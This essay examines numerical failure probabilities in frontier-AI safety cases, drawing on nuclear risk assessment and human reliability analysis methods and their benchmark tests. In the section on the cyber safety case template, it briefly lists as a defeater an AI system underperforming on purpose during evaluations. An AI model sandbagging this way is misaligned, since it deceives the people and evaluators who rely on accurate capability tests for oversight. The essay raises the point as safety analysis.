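# Numerical failure probabilities in AI safety cases and the evidence from human reliability analysis

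## Safety cases, failure probabilities and human reliability analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms, often because a regulator requires one before the system can run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

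Some people want a safety case for AI to state how likely failure is, and heavy industry shows why that is attractive. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes how refineries sort hundreds of hazards by order of magnitude (1 in 10 a year, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000). The highest risk that such a plant routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one death. Managers can compare figures like these, set a limit, and see how much risk a repair removes, which they can't do if told only that the plant is "safe enough". But the figures help only if they are roughly right, and nuclear engineers have spent about fifty years learning how hard it is to estimate the chance that a person will fail.

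### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a top-level claim about the whole system that is too broad to check directly. The writer repeatedly splits this claim into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough that a test result, a record or an expert's report can provide evidence for or against it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case for one kind of harm, the use of an AI system in cyberattacks. The main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and the second is that the system poses no risk of novel ones.

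In the branch on conventional attacks, the developer first describes a way that harm could occur, such as a person with no technical expertise using the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Because nobody can test this on a real power grid, the developer picks substitute tasks, in this case "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver recovers a string of characters hidden in a target computer. The developer then sets a threshold, ideally based on how real novices and apprentices score. Finally, evaluators run the AI system on the tasks, and a score below the threshold becomes the evidence at the bottom of the branch.

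Each step down adds an assumption. Someone has to show that these exercises predict success in real attacks, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out what the system can do. The template lists several defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn part of the case. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly, or the system might underperform on purpose.

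Novel attacks are harder to address because the developer cannot list them in advance. The template's evidence is that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case if one turns up, and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that this attaches evidence directly to the claim without an argument connecting the two. The objection looks right, because a promise to watch for new attacks, though useful, does little to show that the system poses "no risk" of them.

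All of this is an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. A developer with a more capable system would use the same structure of claims and evidence, but would have to argue that safeguards contain the system or that it behaves well even when it could do otherwise.

### Failure probability and confidence

The claim about cyber risk implies a probability without giving a number. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so calling a risk acceptable involves a judgement about how often the harm will happen. Goemans and colleagues chose to state the threshold in words. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist.

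Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered what a numerical version of the same template might look like. A developer could claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a certain amount of damage, or more than a certain number of deaths, is no higher than some percentage. That percentage would be a failure probability stated inside the claim, and confidence that the claim is true would be a second number.

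Their everyday example is a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be about 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. The example is closer to a safety case if the forecast itself contains a number, such as a chance of rain below 10%. That number does describe the weather, and how far to trust it depends on such things as whether the forecaster's instruments work and whether the readings came from the right town.

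People who assess aircraft and reactors routinely distinguish how safe a system is from how confident they are in that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that an assurance case (a broader term for a safety case) should provide both. For example, assessors might judge that the probability of failure is below one in a billion per hour and have 95% confidence in that judgement, which means they expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

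The distinction matters because doubt about a claim can swamp a small probability inside it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, showed this with a short piece of algebra. Let *y* be the failure probability that the claim gives as an upper limit, and let *x* be the doubt, so that confidence in the claim is 1 − *x*. If the claim is true, the system fails on a given occasion with probability *y* at most. If the claim is false, assume the worst, that the system is certain to fail. The overall chance of failure is then at most

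(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Suppose that a plant needs a protection system that fails less than 1 time in 1,000, and that the engineers have an argument that it fails less than 1 time in 10,000. For the formula to give 1 in 1,000, they must be at least about 99.91% confident in their argument (a doubt of no more than about 0.0009). At 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1 in 20, and it would still give about 1 in 20 if the claimed failure probability were one in a million.

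This worst case is harsh, because a system whose safety argument is mistaken seldom fails every time. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that milder assumptions are possible, though harder to defend. If the engineers could show that their claim was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, then 95% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 would bring the limit down to about 6 in 10,000, which is still six times the claimed figure.

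In practice assessors have dealt with the problem by reducing the claimed reliability. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, they cut the reliability credited to the main protection system tenfold because of doubts about how the software had been developed. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts from several European countries to judge the failure probability of a safety function in a nuclear case study. Three of them gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it would fail less than 1 time in 100, yet the average of their beliefs was 1 in 100, because the small chance that the system was much worse pulled the average up. Twelve people are too few to establish much about experts in general, but the effect on the average is arithmetic and will appear wherever beliefs have a long tail towards high failure rates.

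Trust in an argument can be expressed without a number. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) offer a method for combining numerical confidence estimates across a whole safety case, but recommend it as an extra tool. Their main tests remain whether the logic holds and whether the argument survives determined challenge.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

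For a nuclear plant, the failure probability in a claim usually comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that breaks accidents into chains of events and gives each event a probability. The *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the steps. Analysts list the initiating events that could start an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each occurs. They then work out which further failures would lead to reactor core damage. For each chain, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the later failures, and they add up the results for chains that end the same way.

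In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average, and the backup pump fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. The frequency of losing cooling is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The 1 in 100 has to be the probability that the pump fails *given that the pipe has broken*. If water from the burst pipe floods the pump room, 1 in 100 is far too low, and so is the calculated frequency. Analysts therefore look especially hard for single causes that can disable several components together.

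The hard part is finding realistic numbers to multiply, which able people failed to do for two decades. Bartel (2016) describes their attempts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1953 the director of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a "chain of events", estimating each link separately and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, the failure records did not suit the statistics, and the statisticians did not know reactors while the engineers did not know statistics. In 1957 a government study known as WASH-740 estimated alarming consequences for a major accident at a civilian reactor, but nobody had a method for estimating how probable they were.

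WASH-1400, the first full-scope PRA, came out in 1975 after more than fifty people had worked on it for three years. PRA has since become a routine part of American nuclear regulation. The NRC still warns that the results are uncertain and do not reduce to a single number, and it relies on safety margins and several layers of protection to cover what the models miss.

### Why human error needed a probability

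Plants depend on their maintenance staff and control-room crews. Maintenance staff test and repair equipment and put it back into service, and they sometimes leave a valve in the wrong position. When something goes wrong, the control-room crew has to work out what is happening and carry out the right procedure in time.

Suppose the backup pump does not start by itself, and the crew has twenty minutes to notice the falling water level and switch it on. After a pipe break, the plant can now lose cooling because the pump fails or because nobody starts it. If crews fail to start it 1 time in 100, the total probability of losing cooling roughly doubles, to 2 in 100,000 a year. If they fail 1 time in 10, it rises to about 11 in 100,000, and the pump's reliability hardly affects it. An analyst who leaves the crew out of the model is in effect assuming that the crew never fails.

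Human actions can contribute just as much to risk in real assessments. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* summarises figures from NUREG-1560, an NRC review of plant PRAs. During some accidents in pressurised water reactors, the crew has to switch the emergency pumps to water collected at the bottom of the reactor building. That action accounted for between 1% and 16% of the estimated frequency of core damage, depending on the plant, with an average of 6%. Sometimes a single human action was involved in as much as 40%. If the failure probability assigned to such an action is wrong by a factor of ten, the result for the whole plant changes.

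Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies human failures and estimates how likely they are. Its unit is the human failure event (HFE), a precisely defined failure by people to do a required task, usually within a time limit. For example, "the crew fails to start the backup pump within twenty minutes of the pipe break" is an HFE, but "the operator makes a mistake" is too vague to be one. An HFE may be an omission, as in this example, or a wrong action, such as shutting off a pump that the plant needs. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* uses the term in place of "human error", which it defines to exclude malevolent behaviour such as sabotage.

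The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that the HFE occurs when the situation calls for the task. In the example it was first 0.01 and then 0.1. Analysts estimate the HEP by considering performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions that make error more or less likely. A crew that has practised the task, with a clear procedure and plenty of time, should do better than a tired one facing several alarms and a confusing display. The methods differ in which PSFs they include and how they convert them into an HEP.

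WASH-1400 already contained an analysis of this kind, and Swain and Guttmann (1980) expanded it into a guide for other analysts in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Good data remained scarce, because serious accidents are rare and crews seldom have to perform the tasks that matter most in one. Under the NRC definition, an HRA may draw on data, models or expert judgement, so when data are scarce, analysts have to rely on models and judgement. According to an NRC report on HERA, the agency's database of information on human performance, practitioners regard HRA as a significant source of uncertainty in PRA results, mainly because good data are lacking.

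### From human error to AI failure

Even so, HRA analysts have advantages that many people who estimate AI failure lack. They assess a defined task with a time limit. The people who perform it are trained and follow written procedures, and an analyst can interview them or watch them in a simulator. Researchers have also compared the analysts' estimates with one another and with what people did. If trained analysts in the nuclear industry disagree about human error even with detailed task descriptions, it is unclear how much anyone should trust a probability of AI failure in a safety case.

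Using evidence from human reliability analysis (HRA) to judge failure probabilities in AI safety cases is an argument from analogy, and the two fields differ in ways that could make the AI estimates either more or less reliable. Evaluators can put an AI system through the same task thousands of times, which nobody can do with a control-room crew, so some AI failure rates may be based on much better counts than any human error probability. But people who misuse an AI system are trying to make its safeguards fail, and HRA excludes malevolent behaviour. The strength of the analogy depends on what tests of HRA found and on whether the causes of disagreement in HRA are also present in AI.

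## How human error probabilities are calculated

An analyst who needs a human error probability (HEP) can look up error rates in a handbook, read a probability off a curve of time against failure, multiply a standard rate by factors for bad conditions, or ask people who know the plant. The NRC's 2006 *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* covers ten methods and tools common in American regulation. It was partly a response to two frequent criticisms of HRA: that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently, and that methods with different assumptions give different results.

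This section follows the earlier example through the calculations to make both complaints easier to understand. In that example, the crew has twenty minutes to start the backup pump after a pipe break.

### A handbook of error rates

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, and several later methods use its numbers. The analyst divides a job into small steps, looks up how often people get each kind of step wrong, and combines the results.

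Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, divide the calculation into twelve stages. Analysts visit the plant and walk through the task with the staff. They list the steps and the errors someone could make in each, then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at every step. They assign each failure branch a probability from the handbook's tables, then adjust it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs) such as stress and for cases where one error makes another more likely. Finally, they account for chances to notice and undo an error, and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure.

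Suppose the crew has correctly worked out that it must start the pump. The operator could still get the procedure step wrong or turn the wrong switch. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites a handbook rate of 0.001 for each error when the procedure is short and the controls are in clearly separated groups. The two rates add up to about 0.002. Under high stress, the handbook multiplies the rates by up to five for a skilled operator, which would bring the total to about 0.01, and by up to ten for a novice.

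Swain and Guttmann based their error rates on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other process industries, the military, and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, as well as on expert opinion. According to Bell and Swain, most of the estimates are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour. Extrapolation is reasonable for reading a meter, which is much the same job in a chemical works as in a reactor control room. It is much less useful for estimating how often operators misunderstand an accident, and Bell and Swain acknowledged that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision.

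Each rate has uncertainty bounds, which run roughly from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Bell and Swain explain that the bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. Analysts put these probabilities into a PRA, but Swain and Guttmann made a modest claim for them in the 1980 draft of the handbook, describing them as adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants".

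The analyst has to decide how finely to divide the task, which table entry is the closest match, and how far the situation differs from the one the tables describe. Unless otherwise stated, the rates in the tables apply to a plant in normal operation, with no emergency, average management controls, and qualified staff who have been in their posts for at least six months. The analyst must therefore adjust them for an event such as a pipe break. Bell and Swain call even the decision about whether a plant is normal by industry standards "highly subjective". Analysts also concentrate on whether staff carry out their instructions correctly, and only occasionally consider actions that no instruction mentions. For example, they would usually leave out the possibility that an operator shuts an unrelated valve by mistake.

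### Dependence between tasks

Suppose that a colleague checks that the pump is running and, working independently, would miss a stopped pump 1 time in 100. If the operator also fails 1 time in 100, both would fail 1 time in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But they read the same panel and use the same procedure, and the checker may assume that the operator got it right. THERP therefore has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability that a task fails when the task before it has failed. In the table, *k* is the probability that the later task would fail if the tasks were independent.

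| Level of dependence | Failure probability after an earlier failure | Value if *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

With high dependence, the probability that the operator and the checker both fail is 0.01 × 0.505, or about 1 in 200. This is about fifty times the probability if their failures were independent. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

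Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five equations have the form

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *a* is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. When *k* is small, the answer is close to *a* whatever *k* is. At low dependence, cutting *k* from 0.01 to 0.0001 only reduces the result from about 0.06 to 0.05. An analyst could spend weeks refining the checker's error rate and hardly change the estimate, because the 5% dominates it.

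Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the 5% or the other intermediate weights. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to measure *a* with student operators starting up a reactor on a simplified simulator, because professionals made too few errors on it to be useful. In one pair of tasks, students failed the earlier task in five of fifteen trials and also failed the later one in one of those five, which gives an *a* of about 20%. The eight listed pairs range from 20% to 100%, all above the weight for moderate dependence. But one of the 100% values comes from a single student who failed both tasks. Every listed pair also had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have given a value of zero. The experiment demonstrates a way to estimate the weights,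 but it is too small to establish their values.

The equations also only raise the later failure probability, so they cannot represent an operator who notices a mistake and takes more care over the next step.

### Time curves

In an emergency, diagnosing the problem is often harder than carrying out the right response. Several methods treat diagnosis as mainly a matter of time and use a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that the crew has not yet made the correct diagnosis after a given number of minutes. One set of THERP values starts at 1 for the first minute and falls to 0.1 at twenty minutes, 0.01 at thirty minutes and 0.001 at an hour.

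Swain developed the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure (ASEP) in 1987 as a less labor-intensive version of THERP, for engineers who had little support from HRA specialists. Liao, Bone and colleagues describe the procedure in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2012). The analyst estimates the total time the crew has and subtracts the time it needs to carry out the response, which leaves the time available for diagnosis. The analyst then uses a curve to convert that time into the probability that the crew fails to diagnose the problem in time, and adds the probability of an error in carrying out the response.

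Small differences in the time estimates can change the result tenfold. Suppose the crew in the pump example has 35 minutes. An analyst who estimates that the response takes 5 minutes leaves 30 for diagnosis and gets an error probability of 0.01 from the THERP values above. An analyst who estimates 15 minutes leaves 20 and gets 0.1.

ASEP analysts can also leave out diagnosis. Modern emergency procedures often tell crews how to respond to symptoms, such as a falling water level, before anyone has identified the accident. Some analysts therefore assume that once the crew has opened the right procedure there is nothing left to diagnose, and they count only errors in carrying it out. Liao and colleagues criticise ASEP for giving too little guidance on when this is justified. Crews in simulators still had to do a good deal of interpretation with the procedure open. Analysts must also choose levels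 for stress and response complexity, again with limited guidance. ASEP relies heavily on THERP for its numbers, so its data have the same weaknesses.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that American utilities fund, took its curve from measured response times instead. Its method is called HCR/ORE, for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments. Analysts assume that the logarithms of crews' response times follow a bell curve, and calculate the probability that a crew has not responded in time as

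*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*w/*T*½)/σ).

*T*w is the time available for the crew to decide, *T*½ is the median time that crews take, and σ measures how much that time varies between crews. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose that the crew has the full twenty minutes to decide and that σ is 0.5. The formula gives a probability of about 0.03 if the median crew takes 8 minutes, and about 0.15 if it takes 12. Simulator measurements can show which median is more accurate, but many events have no such measurements, and the analyst has to ask operators or trainers how long they think crews would take.

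Even good measurements leave the probabilities of rare failures uncertain. With a median of 5 minutes, the formula gives about 0.003, or three crews in a thousand. No simulator programme has put thousands of crews through the same accident, so this figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve's tail, where there are hardly any observations. That shape is also doubtful, because a crew that has misunderstood its instruments may go on misunderstanding them however much time it has.

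### Decision trees for causes

EPRI introduced the cause-based decision tree method (CBDT) alongside HCR/ORE to cover errors by crews that have plenty of time. Each of its eight trees represents one way such an error could happen. Four concern information, which may be missing, misleading, misread or overlooked. The other four concern the crew's use of the procedure. The crew may skip a step, misunderstand an instruction, misread the logic of a decision, or deliberately do something else.

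For each tree, the analyst answers a series of questions that lead to a branch with a printed probability. The questions for a skipped step include whether the instruction is easy to see, whether the crew has several procedures open at once, and whether the operators mark their place. The analyst adds the eight probabilities together, reduces them if somebody is likely to catch the error, and adds the chance of a slip in carrying out the response, usually from THERP.

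In an invented example, the trees give 0.003 for skipping a step, 0.002 for misreading the water level, and almost zero for the other six. The total is 0.005. If the analyst believes the shift supervisor would catch half of these errors, the total falls to 0.0025.

Analysts have less room to disagree when they answer yes or no than when they choose a number, although they can still differ over whether an instruction is "easy to see". They have more freedom in deciding how much credit to give the supervisor. The probabilities at the ends of the branches come largely from adapted THERP values, and from judgement where THERP has none. The analyst must also decide whether to use the trees or the HCR/ORE curve for a given event, and the two can give very different results. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, which also starts from ways of failing but groups them by mental and team functions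 such as detection and decision-making.

### Standard rates and multipliers

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, replaces the handbook's many tables with two standard rates and eight PSFs. It began in 1995 as a simple method for NRC risk analysts. NRC guidance has five steps. The analyst classifies the event as diagnosis, action or both, rates the PSFs, calculates the HEP, adjusts it for dependence on earlier failures, and checks it against a minimum value.

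The base rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The eight PSFs are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions, more than 1 for bad ones and sometimes less than 1 for good ones. If *N* is the base rate and *M* is the product of all the multipliers, then normally

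HEP = *N* × *M*.

With several bad conditions, this can give a "probability" greater than 1. When three or more factors are negative, the analyst therefore uses

HEP = *N* × *M* / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1),

which always stays below 1.

In a hypothetical example, two analysts use SPAR-H to estimate the chance that the crew fails to diagnose the loss of cooling water. They have read the same description of the event and agree that stress is high. Analyst A rates the situation as highly complex and the displays as poor, while Analyst B rates the situation as moderately complex and the displays as normal. Both rate all other factors as normal.

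| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Complexity | × 5 | × 2 |
| Displays and controls | × 10 | × 1 |
| Product of the multipliers | 100 | 4 |
| Base rate times product | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Final HEP | 0.50 (corrected) | 0.04 |

Analyst A has three negative factors and so applies the correction, which gives 1 / (0.01 × 99 + 1), or about 0.50. Analyst B has only two and leaves the result at 0.04. The answers differ about twelvefold, although both analysts followed the method correctly and neither gave any factor an extreme rating.

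The gap between the analysts' figures also changes the estimate for the whole plant. In the earlier example, the pipe broke once in 1,000 years and the pump failed 1 time in 100. The plant loses cooling about once in 2,000 years with Analyst A's figure for the crew, and about once in 20,000 with Analyst B's. If the regulator's limit lay between the two, whether the plant met it would depend on the choice of analyst.

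The correction can also lower the HEP when conditions get worse. Suppose that an inexperienced crew (× 10) has poor displays (× 10) and everything else is normal. The correction does not apply with only two negative factors, so the HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which means the crew is certain to fail. If the crew is also under high stress (× 2), there are three negative factors, so the correction applies and the HEP drops to 0.67.

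Boring and Blackman traced most of the numbers in SPAR-H to their origins, which the manual had not explained clearly. The error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's value for a control-room diagnosis within thirty minutes. The 0.001 for action matches an estimate in WASH-1400 for operating a switch by mistake, and several similar entries in THERP. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is therefore weak evidence that either is right. If THERP's rates are wrong, ASEP, CBDT and SPAR-H are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

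The developers relied more on guesswork for the multipliers. They used expert judgement to match most of them to entries in THERP, and the match was sometimes loose. THERP suggests that working without a written procedure about doubles the error rate, but the 1995 version of SPAR-H multiplied it by ten. The developers had no figure for poor teamwork, so they reasoned that it was about as bad as poor training or a missing procedure and again chose ten. They gave an operator who was unfit for duty a multiplier of 25, as a cautious placeholder. They later added multipliers below 1 for good conditions, which they inferred by judgement, with no direct link to THERP or to data.

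The method assumes that the factors can be multiplied. However, a confusing display probably matters more to a stressed crew than to a calm one. An analyst may also mark down both complexity and displays for the same difficulty, which counts it twice. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply or act independently, and leave the matter to further research.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, also uses multipliers, but applies to any industry. The analyst first matches the job to one of nine generic task types, each with its own base rate. Restoring a system to a working state by following a procedure, with some checking, has a rate of 0.003. A complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill has a rate of 0.16, so choosing between these two types changes the answer about fiftyfold.

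The analyst then picks from 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. It is 17 for an unfamiliar task and 11 for a shortage of time, but only about 1.2 for ill health. The full effect seldom applies, so the analyst also estimates what proportion of it is present. If *E* is the maximum multiplier and *p* is the proportion, the base rate is multiplied by

(*E* − 1) × *p* + 1.

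If the pump task has a base rate of 0.003 and the analyst judges the time shortage to be 40% of the worst case, the multiplier is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and the HEP is 0.015. The HEP would be 0.006 at 10% and 0.027 at 80%. HEART has no scale for judging whether having twenty minutes to start a pump is 10% or 80% of the worst case.

The evidence behind HEART's multipliers comes from published experiments. To check that evidence, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but a condition passed if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence challenged it. For example, conflict between short-term and long-term goals kept its multiplier although Bell and Williams found no systematic research on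 it.

The reviewers raised the other six multipliers. The multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures went from 1.2 to 3, and the one for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2. The multiplier for unnecessary extra team members went from 1.03 to 1.2. The only new evidence for that change was a study of driving tests, in which candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail with another person in the car. It is doubtful how far this result applies to a control room. One of the two reviewers invented HEART, though both published their selection criteria and were open about the gaps.

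### Scenarios and expert judgement

The methods described so far all start from a published number. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which grew out of NRC work on operating experience in the 1990s, starts with a search for what could make a competent crew do the wrong thing. The analysts, who should include people who run the plant or train its crews, first describe the expected course of the accident. They then look for departures from it that would make a wrong action seem right. For each departure, they estimate how likely it is and how likely the crew is to fail if it occurs, and multiply the two. They then add up the results.

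In the pump example, the water gauge might be stuck at a high reading, so that the crew sees no reason to start the pump. Suppose that this happens in 2% of pipe breaks and that half of crews would then fail, while only 1 in 1,000 would fail with a working gauge. The HEP is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011.

Nearly all of it comes from the stuck gauge. A SPAR-H analyst who rated the displays as they normally are would have missed this.

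In ATHEANA, the figure of one half comes from a panel of experts, who discuss the scenario and try to agree on a probability. They have a rough scale on which "likely" means about 0.5, "infrequently" about 0.1 and "unlikely" about 0.01. If the panel had settled on 0.1 for the stuck gauge, the HEP would have been 0.003 instead of 0.011. The panel can use plant records or simulator results, but often none closely match the scenario.

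In MERMOS, a method developed by the French electricity company EDF, analysts treat the crew, the procedures and the control room as a single system with a mission, such as restoring cooling within twenty minutes. They assume that this system usually fails because it is carrying out a sensible plan that no longer suits the state of the plant. They write short accounts of how that could happen, each describing a situation, a way of operating that the situation encourages, and why the crew does not change the plan in time.

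For example, the crew might be busy with an electrical fault when the pipe breaks (0.1), decide to finish with it before turning to the water level (0.3), and have nobody free to notice the mistake before the twenty minutes are up (0.1). Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.003. The analysts do the same for every other account, then add up the results, plus a small allowance for accounts nobody thought of. The probabilities are expert judgements, which EDF's analysts base partly on watching crews in simulators.

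In both methods, the most important choice is which scenarios to include. A team that thinks of five ways to fail will usually arrive at a higher HEP than a team that thinks of two, even if they agree on every scenario they share. The result therefore depends partly on how imaginative the analysts were and how long they searched.

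## Early tests against other analysts and recorded error rates

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, gave teams of analysts the same plant and the same tasks and compared the human error probabilities (HEPs) they estimated. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked thirty analysts to estimate error rates that had already been recorded. The Ispra teams disagreed badly with one another, while Kirwan's analysts did fairly well, but these results conflict less than they seem to.

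### The Ispra exercise

*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, representing industry, utilities, licensing bodies and research institutes. The exercise was one of four that the Centre ran to find out how uncertain probabilistic risk assessments were. The other three dealt with system reliability, common-cause failures and the modelling of whole accident sequences, according to *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991).

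*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the exercise, which concerned the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German pressurised water reactor. The teams first analysed routine testing and maintenance, which staff carry out from written procedures. Each team received the procedures, descriptions of the systems and their control panels, and a video of the tasks, and chose its own methods. The organisers could hardly compare the results because the teams had divided the work differently or concentrated on different parts of it.

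The organisers then narrowed the task to two failures, one in which staff do not notice that a check valve has failed and one in which they leave venting valves open after a test. They also told every team to use both THERP (the handbook method) and SLIM (the Success Likelihood Index Methodology). In SLIM, judges rate the conditions of a task and weight them by importance to produce an index, which the analyst converts into an HEP by comparison with tasks whose HEPs are known. The estimates still varied widely. Poucet attributed this to differences in how the teams interpreted the event, how finely they divided it, which actions they thought necessary, and how they treated dependence and the chance of correcting an error.

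In a third round, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one failure, the unnoticed valve fault, and the teams only had to fill in the numbers. Their answers moved closer together but still differed considerably, so modelling had not caused all the disagreement. Teams using THERP sometimes looked in different tables, and often picked different entries from the same table.

Boring and colleagues conclude that even with the modelling differences removed, the HEPs in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude separate a crew that fails 1 time in 10 from one that fails 1 time in 10,000. Boring and colleagues were more troubled by disagreement among analysts using the same method than by disagreement between methods. THERP gave the most consistent results. Its results also agreed well with SLIM's, but some teams had used THERP values to set the SLIM scale,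 so the agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

In a separate emergency task, the plant loses its outside electricity supply, the reactor and turbine shut down, and the crew has forty minutes before the water in the steam generators falls to a critical level. The teams again chose their own methods, broke up the task differently, and arrived at considerably different HEPs. Many used HCR, a time curve that preceded the HCR/ORE method, and its results varied more than THERP's. Disagreement among the teams about how long the crew needed could explain this, since a few minutes can change the HEP from such a curve tenfold.

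More detailed analysis did not necessarily help. The teams that divided tasks most finely tended to miss the most important errors, perhaps because the significant actions got lost among the minor ones. They also elaborated on details that the documents did not support.

Nobody recorded how much experience the teams in the exercise had with SLIM, so some of the spread in their estimates may reflect unfamiliarity with the method. The organisers also compared single figures without uncertainty bounds, and Boring and colleagues point out that the bounds might have overlapped. Overlap could excuse a tenfold disagreement, but bounds wide enough to cover a thousandfold one would be almost useless to a regulator.

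The organisers also had no record of how often staff made these errors, which was a more serious gap. They could show that most of the teams must have been wrong, but not which team was closest. Even agreement among all fifteen would not have shown that their estimate was accurate.

### Kirwan's comparison with recorded error rates

Kirwan's test compared analysts' estimates with recorded error rates. It covered three methods in wide use in the British nuclear industry: THERP, HEART, and JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information), which Kirwan had developed for nuclear chemical plants. Ten analysts used each method, and the researchers screened them for experience with it. All thirty had two days to model and quantify the errors in the same thirty tasks, without seeing the recorded rates.

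The tasks came from CORE-DATA, a database of human error rates. Twenty-nine of the rates came from observation in operating plants or simulators, and the remaining one was itself an expert judgement.

On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study that applies HEART to medicine labels, gives the range across analysts as 60% to 87%, which is 18 to 26 of the 30 tasks. The best HEART analyst got 23 tasks within a factor of ten. None of the three methods was clearly better than the others, although JHEDI gave the most cautious estimates, followed by HEART and then THERP.

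The researchers also checked whether analysts gave higher probabilities to the tasks that people got wrong more often. The correlation between estimates and recorded rates was statistically significant for 23 of the 30 analysts. With thirty tasks, a fairly weak correlation of about 0.36 is enough to pass the usual test, and seven analysts did not reach it.

Both measures are needed because a bad analyst can score well on either one alone. Suppose that most recorded rates lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An analyst who writes "1 in 100" for every task will be within a factor of ten nearly every time without having analysed anything, but these identical estimates will show no correlation with the recorded rates. An analyst whose estimates are all fifty times too high could have an excellent correlation but would never be within a factor of ten. Most of Kirwan's analysts did reasonably well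 on both measures, which is hard to explain unless the methods, or the analysts' experience, provided real information about human error.

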